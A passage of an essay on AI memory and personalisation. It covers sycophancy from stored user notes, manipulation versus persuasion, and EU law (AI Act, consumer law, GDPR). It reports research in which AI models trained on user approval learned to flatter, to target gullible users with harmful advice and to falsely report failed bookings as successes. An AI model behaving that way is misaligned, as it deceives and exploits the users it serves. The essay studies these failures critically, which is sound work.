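The simplest remedy is to leave out memories irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this by including only memories whose text was similar enough to the question. The strictest setting reduced sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it was almost the same as switching memory off, because failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. When a second language model chose the memories instead, fewer irrelevant details leaked into answers, but sycophancy hardly changed.

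This is probably because the memories that cause sycophancy are often relevant. Ning and colleagues tested cases in which every memory was accurate and closely related to the question. Answers were correct 96.0% of the time without the memories and 77.3% of the time with them. Whenever a correct answer became wrong, the new answer followed the memory. The user's support for rent caps is relevant to a question about rent caps, so a relevance filter would let it through.

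A better approach is to let a profile affect style but not facts. Ning and colleagues' system, MemAdapter, does this with a language model that first works out what each memory could and could not justify in various situations. It then writes an instruction for the current question, for example that the user's profession may affect the vocabulary but not the choice of treatment. Finally, it answers the question and checks that each part of the answer is based on a suitable source.

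On PersistBench, MemAdapter reduced sycophancy failures by 21 to 31 points across five memory systems, while a simple instruction to avoid sycophancy reduced them by at most 11.5. But failure rates with MemAdapter were still between 51% and 58.5%. With a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, MemAdapter also reduced accuracy on tasks that required personal memories in three of the five memory systems. Separating style from facts is therefore a sound principle, but current systems apply it unreliably.

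Developers can also improve the notes themselves. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked models a related question. They counted how often a model adopted the user's mistake after answering correctly without any history. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7% of the time when it saw the full conversation, and 41.2% of the time when it saw notes from Mem0, a commercial memory system. The equivalent figures for science and medicine were only 1.1% and 3.5%. The moral questions came from a dataset that excluded controversial norms, so most of these changes were probably errors and not respect for a reasonable conviction.

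Mem0's notes mainly recorded what the user had said and left out the assistant's corrections. If the user in Lyon says that antibiotics cure flu and the assistant corrects her, such a system may store only her belief. When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with summaries of similar length that covered both sides of the conversation, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. This is the most encouraging result among the remedies because it reduced sycophancy without making memory less useful. However, the summaries had no way to update old information, so they might work less well after months of use.

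Jain and colleagues suggest that a system could detect sycophancy by comparing its answer with one it writes without the user's context. They did not test this as a remedy, but Ning and colleagues' results suggest that it could work for factual questions, since the answers without memories were right 96% of the time. If the user in Lyon asked about rent caps, the assistant could write both answers and compare their factual claims. It could keep the personal version if only the length or emphasis differed, and check the evidence again if the facts differed. This would roughly double the computation for each answer, and it would fail whenever the model is sycophantic even without a profile. GPT 4.1 Mini found no fault with the user in 73% of the Reddit conflicts when it had no information about her, so the system would often have compared two flattering answers.

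## When a profile is used to manipulate

A sycophantic assistant tells a user what she wants to hear, while a manipulative one changes what she believes or does by bypassing her reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known weakness. The two can overlap, since flattery can make a user less wary before the assistant tries to sell her something. But an assistant that merely agrees with a user's mistaken belief that antibiotics cure flu doesn't change that belief.

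Persuasion by reasons also changes minds, but it gives the user something she can examine and reject. Suppose the user in Lyon supports a rent cap and the assistant shows her what happened to the supply of flats in another city. The assistant might pick that evidence because her profile shows she cares about housing, and keep it to two sentences because she likes short answers. This is ordinary tailoring, because the profile affects which reasons she sees and how they are worded, but she still weighs the evidence and decides whether to change her mind.

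The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) similarly describe manipulative techniques as those meant to influence behaviour in ways that undermine a person's autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situations in which people are easier to influence.

### Two uses of the same note

Suppose the assistant in Lyon can also shop, and its memory contains the note "buys more when she feels lonely". One Sunday evening she writes that she has spoken to nobody all weekend. One version reminds her of a coat she looked at last week. Another suggests that she call a friend. Both use the same note at the same moment to try to influence what she does next, so neither the personal data nor the timing is enough to make the first manipulative.

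Loneliness is a reason to call a friend, but not a reason to buy a coat. The coat is no warmer or cheaper that evening, so her loneliness helps the sale only by making her less likely to ask whether she needs one. A practical check is to imagine the assistant explaining its timing. "You sound lonely, so you could call your friend" is still a good suggestion, but "You tend to buy things when you are lonely, so here is the coat" would put most people off.

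This check can fail, because some people know that they overspend when they feel low and do it anyway. A paid companion app is a harder case, because loneliness is a reason to consider one, and a lonely user might still accept the offer after an honest explanation. Whether the offer is manipulative depends on details such as whether the assistant hides a commission or leaves out free ways to find company because they earn it nothing.

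Manipulation can still have a good outcome. If the assistant invented a story that her friend was upset, it would have manipulated her even if she called and had a pleasant evening.

### Whether manipulation needs intent

Perhaps no one at the company wanted the assistant to sell coats to lonely people. The developer may have rewarded sales or user approval, and the system may have learned that making offers on evenings when users were lonely increased its reward.

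This can be manipulation even if nobody intended it, although one objection is that the word implies a purpose. An effect on behaviour is not enough, since cold weather makes people buy coats without manipulating them. But training, unlike weather, strengthens the assistant's behaviour precisely because it works on people in a weak moment. That gives the behaviour a function, just as a thorn has the function of keeping animals away although nobody designed it. Intent affects how much the developer is to blame, but not whether the assistant bypassed the user's reasoning.

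The Commission similarly says in its guidelines that the AI Act's ban can cover a system that manipulates people without any human intending it, for example because the system learned to game human feedback. It excludes incidental manipulative behaviour if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

### How training can single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how a system could learn such behaviour. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The roughly 128,000 opening situations fell into four groups: therapy-style chats, failed bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

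At first, all the simulated users gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging drug use and violence in the therapy chats. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, because the users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it.

The team then made most of the therapy users sensible. Only 2% still gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their harmful habits, and the background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to behave harmfully with them and appropriately with almost everyone else.

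Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains one point of approval from each of them and loses one point with everyone else. Giving that answer to everyone would change average approval by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96. Giving it only to susceptible users would raise average approval by 0.02. The small share of susceptible users therefore offered little protection, because training favours targeting them, however few there are, provided that the model can recognise them.

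The model has to recognize susceptible users very accurately, though. With these numbers, a cue that identifies every susceptible user must wrongly flag fewer than one in 49 of the others, or the harmful answers will lose more approval than they gain. The simulated backgrounds made recognition easy. The results held even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible, because the two groups still differed in a way the model could learn. Ten comparisons would rarely identify a susceptible person so reliably, though a memory note that the person has no one else to talk to might do better.

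Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, since the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of booking. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before answering, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

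The study's main weakness is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, but argue that the results matter if even a small minority of real people would respond this way. Similar behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers expect a separate adapter for each user to make the problem worse. An adapter trained only on one susceptible person's approval would not have to learn to distinguish her from 49 other users.

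Evidence from outside the simulations supports parts of this account. Williams and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding answers. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is weaker support, because that model flattered users in general rather than a susceptible few. The 2026 experiments on profiles and sycophancy show that a model can vary its harmful behaviour from person to person, even if no one trained it on their approval.

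### What a small profile adds to persuasion

A system may gain little from knowing whom to target. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 820 people to debate either a human or GPT-4 online. In half the conditions, one debater received basic sociodemographic information about the other.

When GPT-4 had this information, people who debated it had 81.7% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's position than people who debated humans. If 30% of people moved towards a human opponent, about 44% would move towards GPT-4. Without the information, GPT-4's advantage was smaller and not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Human debaters gained nothing from the same information, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field.

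The 81.7% figure compares GPT-4 with humans, so it does not measure the effect of the personal data. That effect is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, which is smaller. The difference is hard to estimate precisely with about 200 people in each of the four conditions, and a significant result in only one of the two GPT-4 conditions does not show that they differ.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more so. Personalization had a smaller effect than either. The successful methods worked by having the model find and use more information. The team checked 466,769 of the models'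 factual claims and found that these methods also made the models less accurate.

The two sets of figures are on different scales, since one is a change in odds and the others are relative increases in persuasive effect. The studies might also give different impressions of personalization for other reasons. Salvi and colleagues' main result includes any advantage GPT-4 has over a human debater, and their smaller sample makes the result more subject to chance. Personal details may also add less to a model that already has strong persuasive training and plenty of facts. And a user who explains her opinion in a conversation has probably told the model more about how to persuade her than her age or education would. The survey suggests that personalization works especially well in interactive exchanges, but this can't fully explain the difference because Hackenburg and colleagues also used conversations.

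The survey also argues that a model with personal information has more options than one without it, so researchers should ask which use of the information works best and how much it helps. The argument holds for an ideal persuader, which could ignore a useless profile, but existing assistants often bring irrelevant memories into their answers, which shows that they often cannot ignore useless information.

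Neither experiment closely resembles the case of the lonely buyer. Both measured opinions, and basic demographic facts do not show when a person is least likely to think a decision through. An assistant with a note about her weak moments could influence her spending much more than an assistant with only her age could influence her politics. A direct test would have the same sales assistant use real memory notes for some users and a stranger's notes for others, then compare what the two groups bought and later regretted. This test would be hard to justify ethically, because it could show an effect only by harming some participants.

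### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain practices. According to the European Commission, the bans apply from 2 February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the bans mean.

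Two of the bans concern manipulation:

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
| Method | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially |
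| Harm | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

An authority has to establish every element, along with a plausible causal link between the method, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) probably does not protect the lonely buyer. The Commission says in its guidelines that anyone may experience loneliness, so it is not a specific social or economic situation. But it adds that exploiting loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) could apply if the assistant exploited her unemployment or heavy debts, which may qualify even when they are temporary.

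The coat offer fits the first part of that ban fairly well. One of the Commission's examples of a manipulative technique is a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data, or exploits their individual vulnerabilities, to the point of causing significant harm. Recital 29, in the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

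Distortion is harder to prove, because authorities normally consider an average member of the targeted group, who might ignore the coat. But the Commission allows them to consider the specific individual when the manipulation is highly personalised. The profile could then become evidence against the company. If she buys on lonely evenings what she passes over on other days, a record of that helps to show that the timing changed her decision.

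The case would most likely fail on harm. One unnecessary coat is a small loss, and EU consumers can usually return online purchases within 14 days. The Commission looks at how severe, lasting and reversible the harm is, how vulnerable the person is, and whether repeated effects add up. A year of such offers that left her in debt might qualify. A small loss for each of 100,000 users probably would not. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission's guidelines require a significant effect in each individual case. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the threshold for both bans is high and that some elements are very subjective.

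Both bans allow the suggestion to call a friend. They most likely also allow the invented story about the friend being upset, because it is deceptive but does no significant harm. The bans therefore cover much less than what people usually mean by manipulation.

The ban can cover the kind of system that Williams and colleagues trained. In another of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them into dangerous exercise. The ban applies even if the provider never intended this, as long as it could expect some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm but did not take appropriate precautions. In the 2024 experiments, ordinary benchmarks missed behaviour aimed at 2% of users, which suggests that they are not a sufficient precaution for a model trained on user approval. A provider could defend itself more convincingly by testing the model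 on the kinds of conversation used in training, including some with susceptible users.

### Where consumer law reaches further

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a transaction that she would not otherwise have taken. It does not require significant harm, so using such a practice to sell a single coat could breach it. An authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and even accurate information can break the rules if its presentation misleads.

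The directive's average-consumer standard is again the difficulty. The directive gives extra protection to people who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity. Whether a practice is aggressive also depends partly on whether the trader exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement would fit that description better than an empty weekend. The directive would not apply if a political campaign used the same note to change her vote, because it covers only commercial practices, whereas the AI Act has no such limit.

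The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The test for vulnerability would expressly include a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair judgement, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, and note that continuing to use a service would count as a transactional decision. An assistant that exploited loneliness to keep a user talking could then break the rules without selling her anything.

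Article 10 of the proposal would ban any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Article 12, which covers personalised advertising, is narrower. It would ban profile-based advertising that targets minors or uses special category data. Special category data includes health data, such as a note that a user has depression, but may not include a note that she feels lonely on Sundays. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 leaves it out.

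The gap matters more now that assistants carry advertising. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to introduce adverts in ChatGPT. Writing for the European Policy Centre after that decision, Goutbeek (2026) notes that more than 100 million Europeans use the service. Surveys indicate that a significant share of them rely on it for emotional support, mental health questions or relationship advice. A company that runs adverts in such a service learns about people's loneliness and also has a reason to sell to them.

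Article 26 of the proposal covers assistants that can make purchases themselves. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether to confirm every contract, some or none. If the provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had another conflict of interest, the assistant would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user had chosen. This would only partly help the lonely buyer. She would learn that the provider was being paid, but not why the offer had arrived that evening, and she would still be lonely when asked to confirm.

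This supports the criticism in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, still welcomes much of it and cites the Commission's estimate that it could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including lost time. The technology industry group CCIA objects instead that the proposal duplicates existing law (*Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026). The two do partly overlap, since the proposal's Article 10 borrows its wording from the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. But that law's ban on manipulative design applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that the 2005 directive or the GDPR covers, so a shop's own assistant can fall outside it.

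The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have yet to take positions on the proposed regulation. If they adopt it, its rules will apply 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, the 2005 directive remains the main consumer law against an assistant that sells to people when they are lonely.

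## When a preference profile counts as profiling or as an automated decision

Consumer law and the bans on manipulation apply when a company misuses a profile. The GDPR applies earlier, as soon as a company holds information about an identifiable person. Its definition of profiling fits most user vectors, and Article 22 sets a much stricter rule for automated decisions. That rule probably doesn't cover most personalised answers, but it may cover an agent that spends its user's money.

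### Why a user vector is profiling

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify her directly or indirectly, for instance from a name, an identification number, location data, an online identifier, or factors specific to her physical, physiological, genetic, mental, economic, cultural or social identity.

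Article 4(4) defines profiling as "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data to "evaluate certain personal aspects" of someone. Its examples include analysing or predicting a person's preferences and interests, how reliable she is, how she behaves, where she goes, and her health, finances or work.

The argument that the Lyon user's vector is profiling has three premises. The first, that the processing is automated, is easy to accept because a program fits her weights by logistic regression. This would be true even if an employee checked the result, since Article 4(4) does not require the processing to be solely automated.

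The second premise is that her ten comparisons are personal data. *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), supports this. An EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The CJEU held that opinions, as an expression of a person's thinking, are "necessarily closely linked to that person". The case concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. Choosing one response over another reveals less than a written comment, but it still expresses an opinion.

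The comparisons must also belong to someone identifiable. Here they belong to an account, and they could be enough to identify the user even without a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, takes a broad view of identification in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to the draft, identifying a person means distinguishing her from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat her differently. A user vector exists so that the assistant can treat each user differently.

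The third premise is that the system evaluates something personal about her. Her weights are estimates of how much she values brevity and agreement, and the system uses them to predict which response she would choose. The definition lists predicting personal preferences as an example of such evaluation.

The vector does more than record her ten choices, although a company could argue otherwise. PReF gave her a weight of 0.54 on agreement, even though her choices were equally consistent with her caring only about brevity. The vector also predicts her choice between responses she has never seen, which is its purpose.

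A better objection is that "evaluate" should mean judging someone, as a credit score does, and that a liking for short answers is too trivial to count. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, give this some support. They say that the word suggests an assessment or judgement about a person, and that sorting people by known characteristics such as age is not necessarily profiling. But a weight on brevity is an estimate, not a known characteristic, and the definition lists preferences alongside reliability without requiring the evaluation to be important or unfavourable. Accepting the label also adds fairly few duties for a company, because the GDPR does not ban profiling as such and most of its duties apply to all personal data.

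### From a saved request to a vector without a name

Suppose the user in Lyon asks the assistant to always answer in French, and it saves her request as a note. The note is personal data because it records her wish in her account. Saving and following it is probably not profiling, because the assistant does what she asked without evaluating her. Using the note to guess her nationality would be profiling.

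Many memory notes are harder to classify. When a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". It turned a single request into a lasting preference, which looks much more like evaluation than storing an instruction does.

A user vector tied to an account is the clearest case of profiling among the examples here. Replacing the user's name with a random code does not change this for the company as long as it can match the code to the account. But the CJEU held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because someone without the key may be unable to identify anyone. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach to data protection law.

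Whether the vectors are personal data for a recipient depends on its role. If a hosting firm stores them on the company's behalf, the EDPB would judge them from the company's perspective, so they remain personal data. If an independent research institute receives them for its own work, the EDPB would judge them from the institute's perspective, and they might be anonymous. An advertising network that used the codes to recognise people and choose adverts for them would have a weak claim that the data are anonymous, since it could treat each person differently without knowing their names.

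The company would still have to tell its users about the institute. In *EDPS v SRB*, when the agency collected people's comments, it had to tell them who would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could later identify them.

To decide whether the institute's copy is anonymous, the EDPB proposes three tests:

- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of values that relates to one individual.
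- No Linkage: as McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* summarises it, no one can link the data to another dataset about the same person.
- No Inference: no one can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data.

Long vectors will often fail the record isolation test. Suppose the institute receives the vectors of a million users, with each weight rounded to one of ten levels. Two weights allow only 100 possible vectors, so on average 10,000 users share each one. Eight weights allow 100 million, and if tastes were spread evenly, about 99% of users would have a unique vector. Real tastes cluster, so the true share would be lower.

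After a failed test, the institute would still have to ask whether it could identify a person from a unique vector, for instance by matching the vector to one fitted to her choices on another service. This would be difficult after ten comparisons, because with eight base functions each weight has a standard error of about 1.8, so a second set of choices could produce a very different vector. But the EDPB warns against relying on such errors, since "noisy data may leak information in unexpected ways". Using fewer weights and rounding them coarsely would be safer.

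### A vector that stays on the phone

If the vector stays on the user's phone, the household exemption in Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR may apply. It excludes processing by an individual in a "purely personal or household activity", such as asking for recipes or thinking through a career change. The exemption matters most when her notes include information about other people, such as a friend's divorce, because she hardly needs protection from her own use of her own data. If she also used the assistant to keep notes on clients, that use would not be purely personal.

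The exemption covers her but not the company. According to recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. This doesn't make every supplier a controller. For example, a firm that sells a word processor does not become responsible for the personal data in its customers' letters.

The developer of a phone assistant has more influence than that, because it chooses the base reward functions, what the app infers and perhaps how long the app keeps it. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions, says that deciding essentials such as the type of data and the duration of processing is enough to count as determining the means. The EDPB, citing an earlier judgment on joint controllers, notes that a company can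 still be responsible even if it cannot see the data.

On the other hand, a developer that receives no data and cannot access the phone has no copy of the vector to show the user, correct or erase, so treating it as the controller would give her little practical protection. The case for leaving such a developer outside the GDPR is reasonable but not certain. It fails if the phone sends the vector to a server with each question, as it might when the language model is too large to run on the phone, because the developer then processes the vector itself, even if it deletes it a second later.

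### Base reward functions trained on many users

The base reward functions are shared, so no single user owns them. But the company learned them from people's choices, so they may still contain personal data about those people.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the EDPB concluded that AI models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model or obtain such data by querying it, even unintentionally. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

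In one example from the 2026 draft, a bank learns from anonymised records that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay loans, then uses this to assess a new applicant. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, but it does not make the original dataset personal, because the applicant was never in it. Similarly, using the base functions to estimate the Lyon user's taste creates a vector that is her personal data, but it does not make the functions her personal data.

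The draft suggests comparing the results produced with and without the data of a person in the training set. If both results support the same conclusion about her, it comes from the population and not from her records. If only the result trained on her choices supports it, the functions have retained something about her.

Base functions learned from many thousands of users have a good chance of counting as anonymous, since one person's choices should hardly change them. But the neural network that computes them may have millions of parameters, and a network that large can memorise unusual text from a prompt. The datasets that Dong and colleagues used also had only five to eight users each, so a function learned from one of those datasets could largely reflect one person's taste. A company would need to test its functions before calling them anonymous, and the GDPR would still have applied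 to collecting and using the training choices.

An adapter trained for one user is much harder to describe as anonymous. Opinion 28/2024 gives the example of a model tuned on recordings of one person's voice to imitate it, and treats such models as containing personal data by design. An adapter that imitates one person's preferences is similar.

The draft guidelines may still change, as the public consultation ends on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) points out that the draft is inconsistent about how sure a company can be once its data pass all three tests. According to SKW Schwarz (2026), talks on amending the GDPR have also touched on the definition of personal data.

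### A note that infers an illness

Suppose the user in Lyon asks for low-sugar recipes, then asks whether she can drink wine with a common diabetes drug, and the assistant saves the note "probably has diabetes". Writing this note is profiling because it uses her questions to evaluate her health. The note is also special category data, which Article 9 bars companies from processing unless an exception applies, such as her explicit consent.

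The company might reply that she never said she was ill. The CJEU dealt with a similar argument in case C-184/20 (2022). A Lithuanian law required an ethics commission to publish officials' declarations of private interests on its website, including the names of their partners. A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce an official's sexual orientation from it. The Court held that publishing such data counts as processing special category data.

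Under the judgment, an indirect inference about diabetes can also be enough for data to count as health data. Article 9 refers to data "revealing" political opinions and data "concerning" health, but the Court rejected the idea that this difference in wording requires a more direct link between health data and the illness.

The word "probably" does not help the company much either. Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* quotes a later judgment under which customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicines are meant for those customers only "with a certain degree of probability". By the same reasoning, the note could be health data even if the user in Lyon had asked about the drug for her father.

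It is less clear how far indirect inference extends. Van Bael & Bellis warn in *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* that deleting sensitive entries may not be enough, because a machine-learning system can infer the same facts from other data. Taken to its limit, this would mean that a saved preference for low-sugar recipes counts as health data, and a company would need an exception such as explicit consent to use it in planning meals.

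A workable test would be whether the system draws the sensitive inference, or whether the data would allow someone to draw it with reasonable confidence. The note about diabetes meets this test, but a weight on brevity does not, because people like short answers for many reasons. The Court has not stated the test in these words, and a cautious company would also treat some less certain inferences as sensitive.

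The running example also contains less obvious sensitive data. The user had hinted at her own view when she compared responses about a rent cap, so the stored comparison can reveal a political opinion. The vector fitted to her choices measures only how much she values brevity and agreement. The company could reduce the sensitive data it holds about her by deleting the comparisons after fitting the vector, but it would still have needed an exception under Article 9 to use them for the fitting.

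A company can separate sensitive data from the rest in memory notes, but it can hardly do so in an adapter. Citing a judgment involving Meta, the EDPB says that a mixed dataset counts as sensitive as a whole if a company cannot process its parts separately. An adapter trained on chats about both diabetes and writing style stores whatever it learned from them in the same weights. If it retained information about the user's diabetes, the whole adapter might need the stricter protection that applies to sensitive data.

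### When an answer becomes a decision

Under Article 22(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be "subject to" a decision based solely on automated processing, which can include profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, is the leading case on what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned OQ down, she asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but would not reveal the factors or their weights. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, decided whether to grant credit.

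The Court held that calculating the score was itself a decision because lenders drew strongly on it, and a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, the agency could have avoided Article 22 by saying it only prepared the decision, while the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated. Verfassungsblog (2023) finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the Court relied on the national court's description of how banks used the score. If banks had often ignored the scores, the result might have been different.

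On this broad reading, an assistant makes a decision whenever it uses its personal reward to select one response over another. The user vector itself could perhaps be a decision, as the credit score was. The word "decision" therefore excludes little, so the dispute is about the other conditions.

No one at the company reviews the assistant's answer, but the user reads it and decides what to do, so it is unclear whether the decision is solely automated. The Article 29 Working Party wanted human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A user who asks where to eat has full authority over that choice. She also has authority over whether to see a doctor, but she may have asked because she lacks the knowledge to judge the answer.

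SCHUFA suggests looking at how closely people follow the output in practice, since the banks were also free to ignore the score. The comparison is imperfect because the user is deciding about herself, whereas the banks were deciding about someone else, and Article 22 mainly protects people from decisions that others make about them.

The Working Party would judge the effect by whether the decision can significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a lasting impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

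### A restaurant, a chest pain and a piano

If the assistant recommends a quiet, cheap restaurant because its profile suggests the user would like one, the worst result is a disappointing dinner. That is far less serious than being refused a loan, so Article 22 does not apply.

Now suppose her chest has felt tight for two hours and she asks whether to go to hospital. Because her profile favours short, reassuring answers, the assistant tells her to rest. If she is having a heart attack, following that advice could kill her, which is clearly a significant effect. But the assistant has not refused her anything, and she can still call an ambulance. The company can argue that it gave advice and left the decision to her.

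That argument is fairly strong for a general assistant, but weak if the assistant controls access to care. If a health insurer's assistant assessed her symptoms and blocked her from booking an appointment, the block would be close to the refusals that Article 22 was written for. An assistant that a clinic tells its patients to consult first falls between these cases. If nearly all of them follow its advice, the clinic would find it harder to distinguish its position from SCHUFA's.

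The case for applying Article 22 is stronger when an agent acts for its user. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a used piano listed at €900. The agent infers from her profile that she dislikes haggling, so it accepts the price without negotiating. If the contract binds her, the decision has a legal effect. Article 22 sets no minimum value for legal effects, so read literally, it could cover even very small purchases.

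The provider could answer that the user is not "subject to" the decision, because the agent carries out her own wishes, much as a standing order pays her rent. This is convincing if she told the agent to accept anything below €950, but less so if the system inferred from a few earlier choices that she would rather pay more than negotiate, because then the price was based on the profile rather than on her instructions.

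Even if Article 22 applies, it does not necessarily forbid the purchase. It allows an automated decision that is necessary for a contract between the person and a controller, that EU or national law authorises, or that rests on her explicit consent. An agent can hardly buy things without accepting prices, but the provider might struggle to show that it had to accept this one without negotiating. Explicit consent would be safer to rely on. Under either the contract or the consent exception, the user must be able to reach a human at the company, put her case and contest the decision. If the agent also relied on the note about diabetes, for instance when buying insurance, the provider would need her explicit consent to that use or a law that permits it for reasons of substantial public interest.

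The provider could avoid much of this by asking her to confirm each purchase. If she sees the price and has a real chance to refuse, the decision is hers. Pressing a button forty times a week without reading is much weaker evidence that she made the decision.

### Whether small influences add up

There is a good case for keeping most personalised answers outside Article 22, because a user can usually ignore an answer, ask again or look elsewhere. The GDPR also distinguishes profiling from automated decisions, and that distinction would have little purpose if every answer shaped by a profile counted as a significant decision.

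A very broad reading would also apply far beyond personalisation. The question about chest pain contains health data whether or not the assistant has a profile. If every consequential answer counted as an automated decision, even an assistant with no memory would need explicit consent and a human reviewer before it could tell someone to call an ambulance. These requirements could do more harm than the answers they were meant to control.

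The opposing argument is that judging each answer separately misses the combined effect of a profile that shapes thousands of answers. Suppose a user asks 200 questions a year about things to buy, and her profile makes her 5 percentage points more likely to choose an option that costs €20 more. On average she spends an extra €200 a year, though no single answer matters much. Small effects could also add up in her choice of news or her willingness to see a doctor, where they are harder to measure.

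The Article 29 Working Party thought that most targeted adverts do not affect people significantly, but that some may, especially if they exploit a known vulnerability. In its example, a person in financial difficulty regularly sees adverts for high-interest loans and falls further into debt, a harm that comes largely from repetition.

Article 22 refers to "a decision", but the law cannot easily treat 200 answers as one decision. Under SCHUFA, a credit score can itself be the decision, so perhaps a stored weight can be too, if later answers draw strongly on it. How strongly they do depends on the tuning. In the earlier antibiotics example, only strong tuning let the weight on agreement come close to determining the answer the way a low score determined the bank's refusal.

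But that deals only with the first half of the SCHUFA argument. The bank's refusal was a single, significant event, whereas a year of slightly altered answers may have no comparable result. The evidence also suggests caution about the size of the effect. In the large persuasion experiments, personalisation changed people's opinions less than persuasive training or instructions did.

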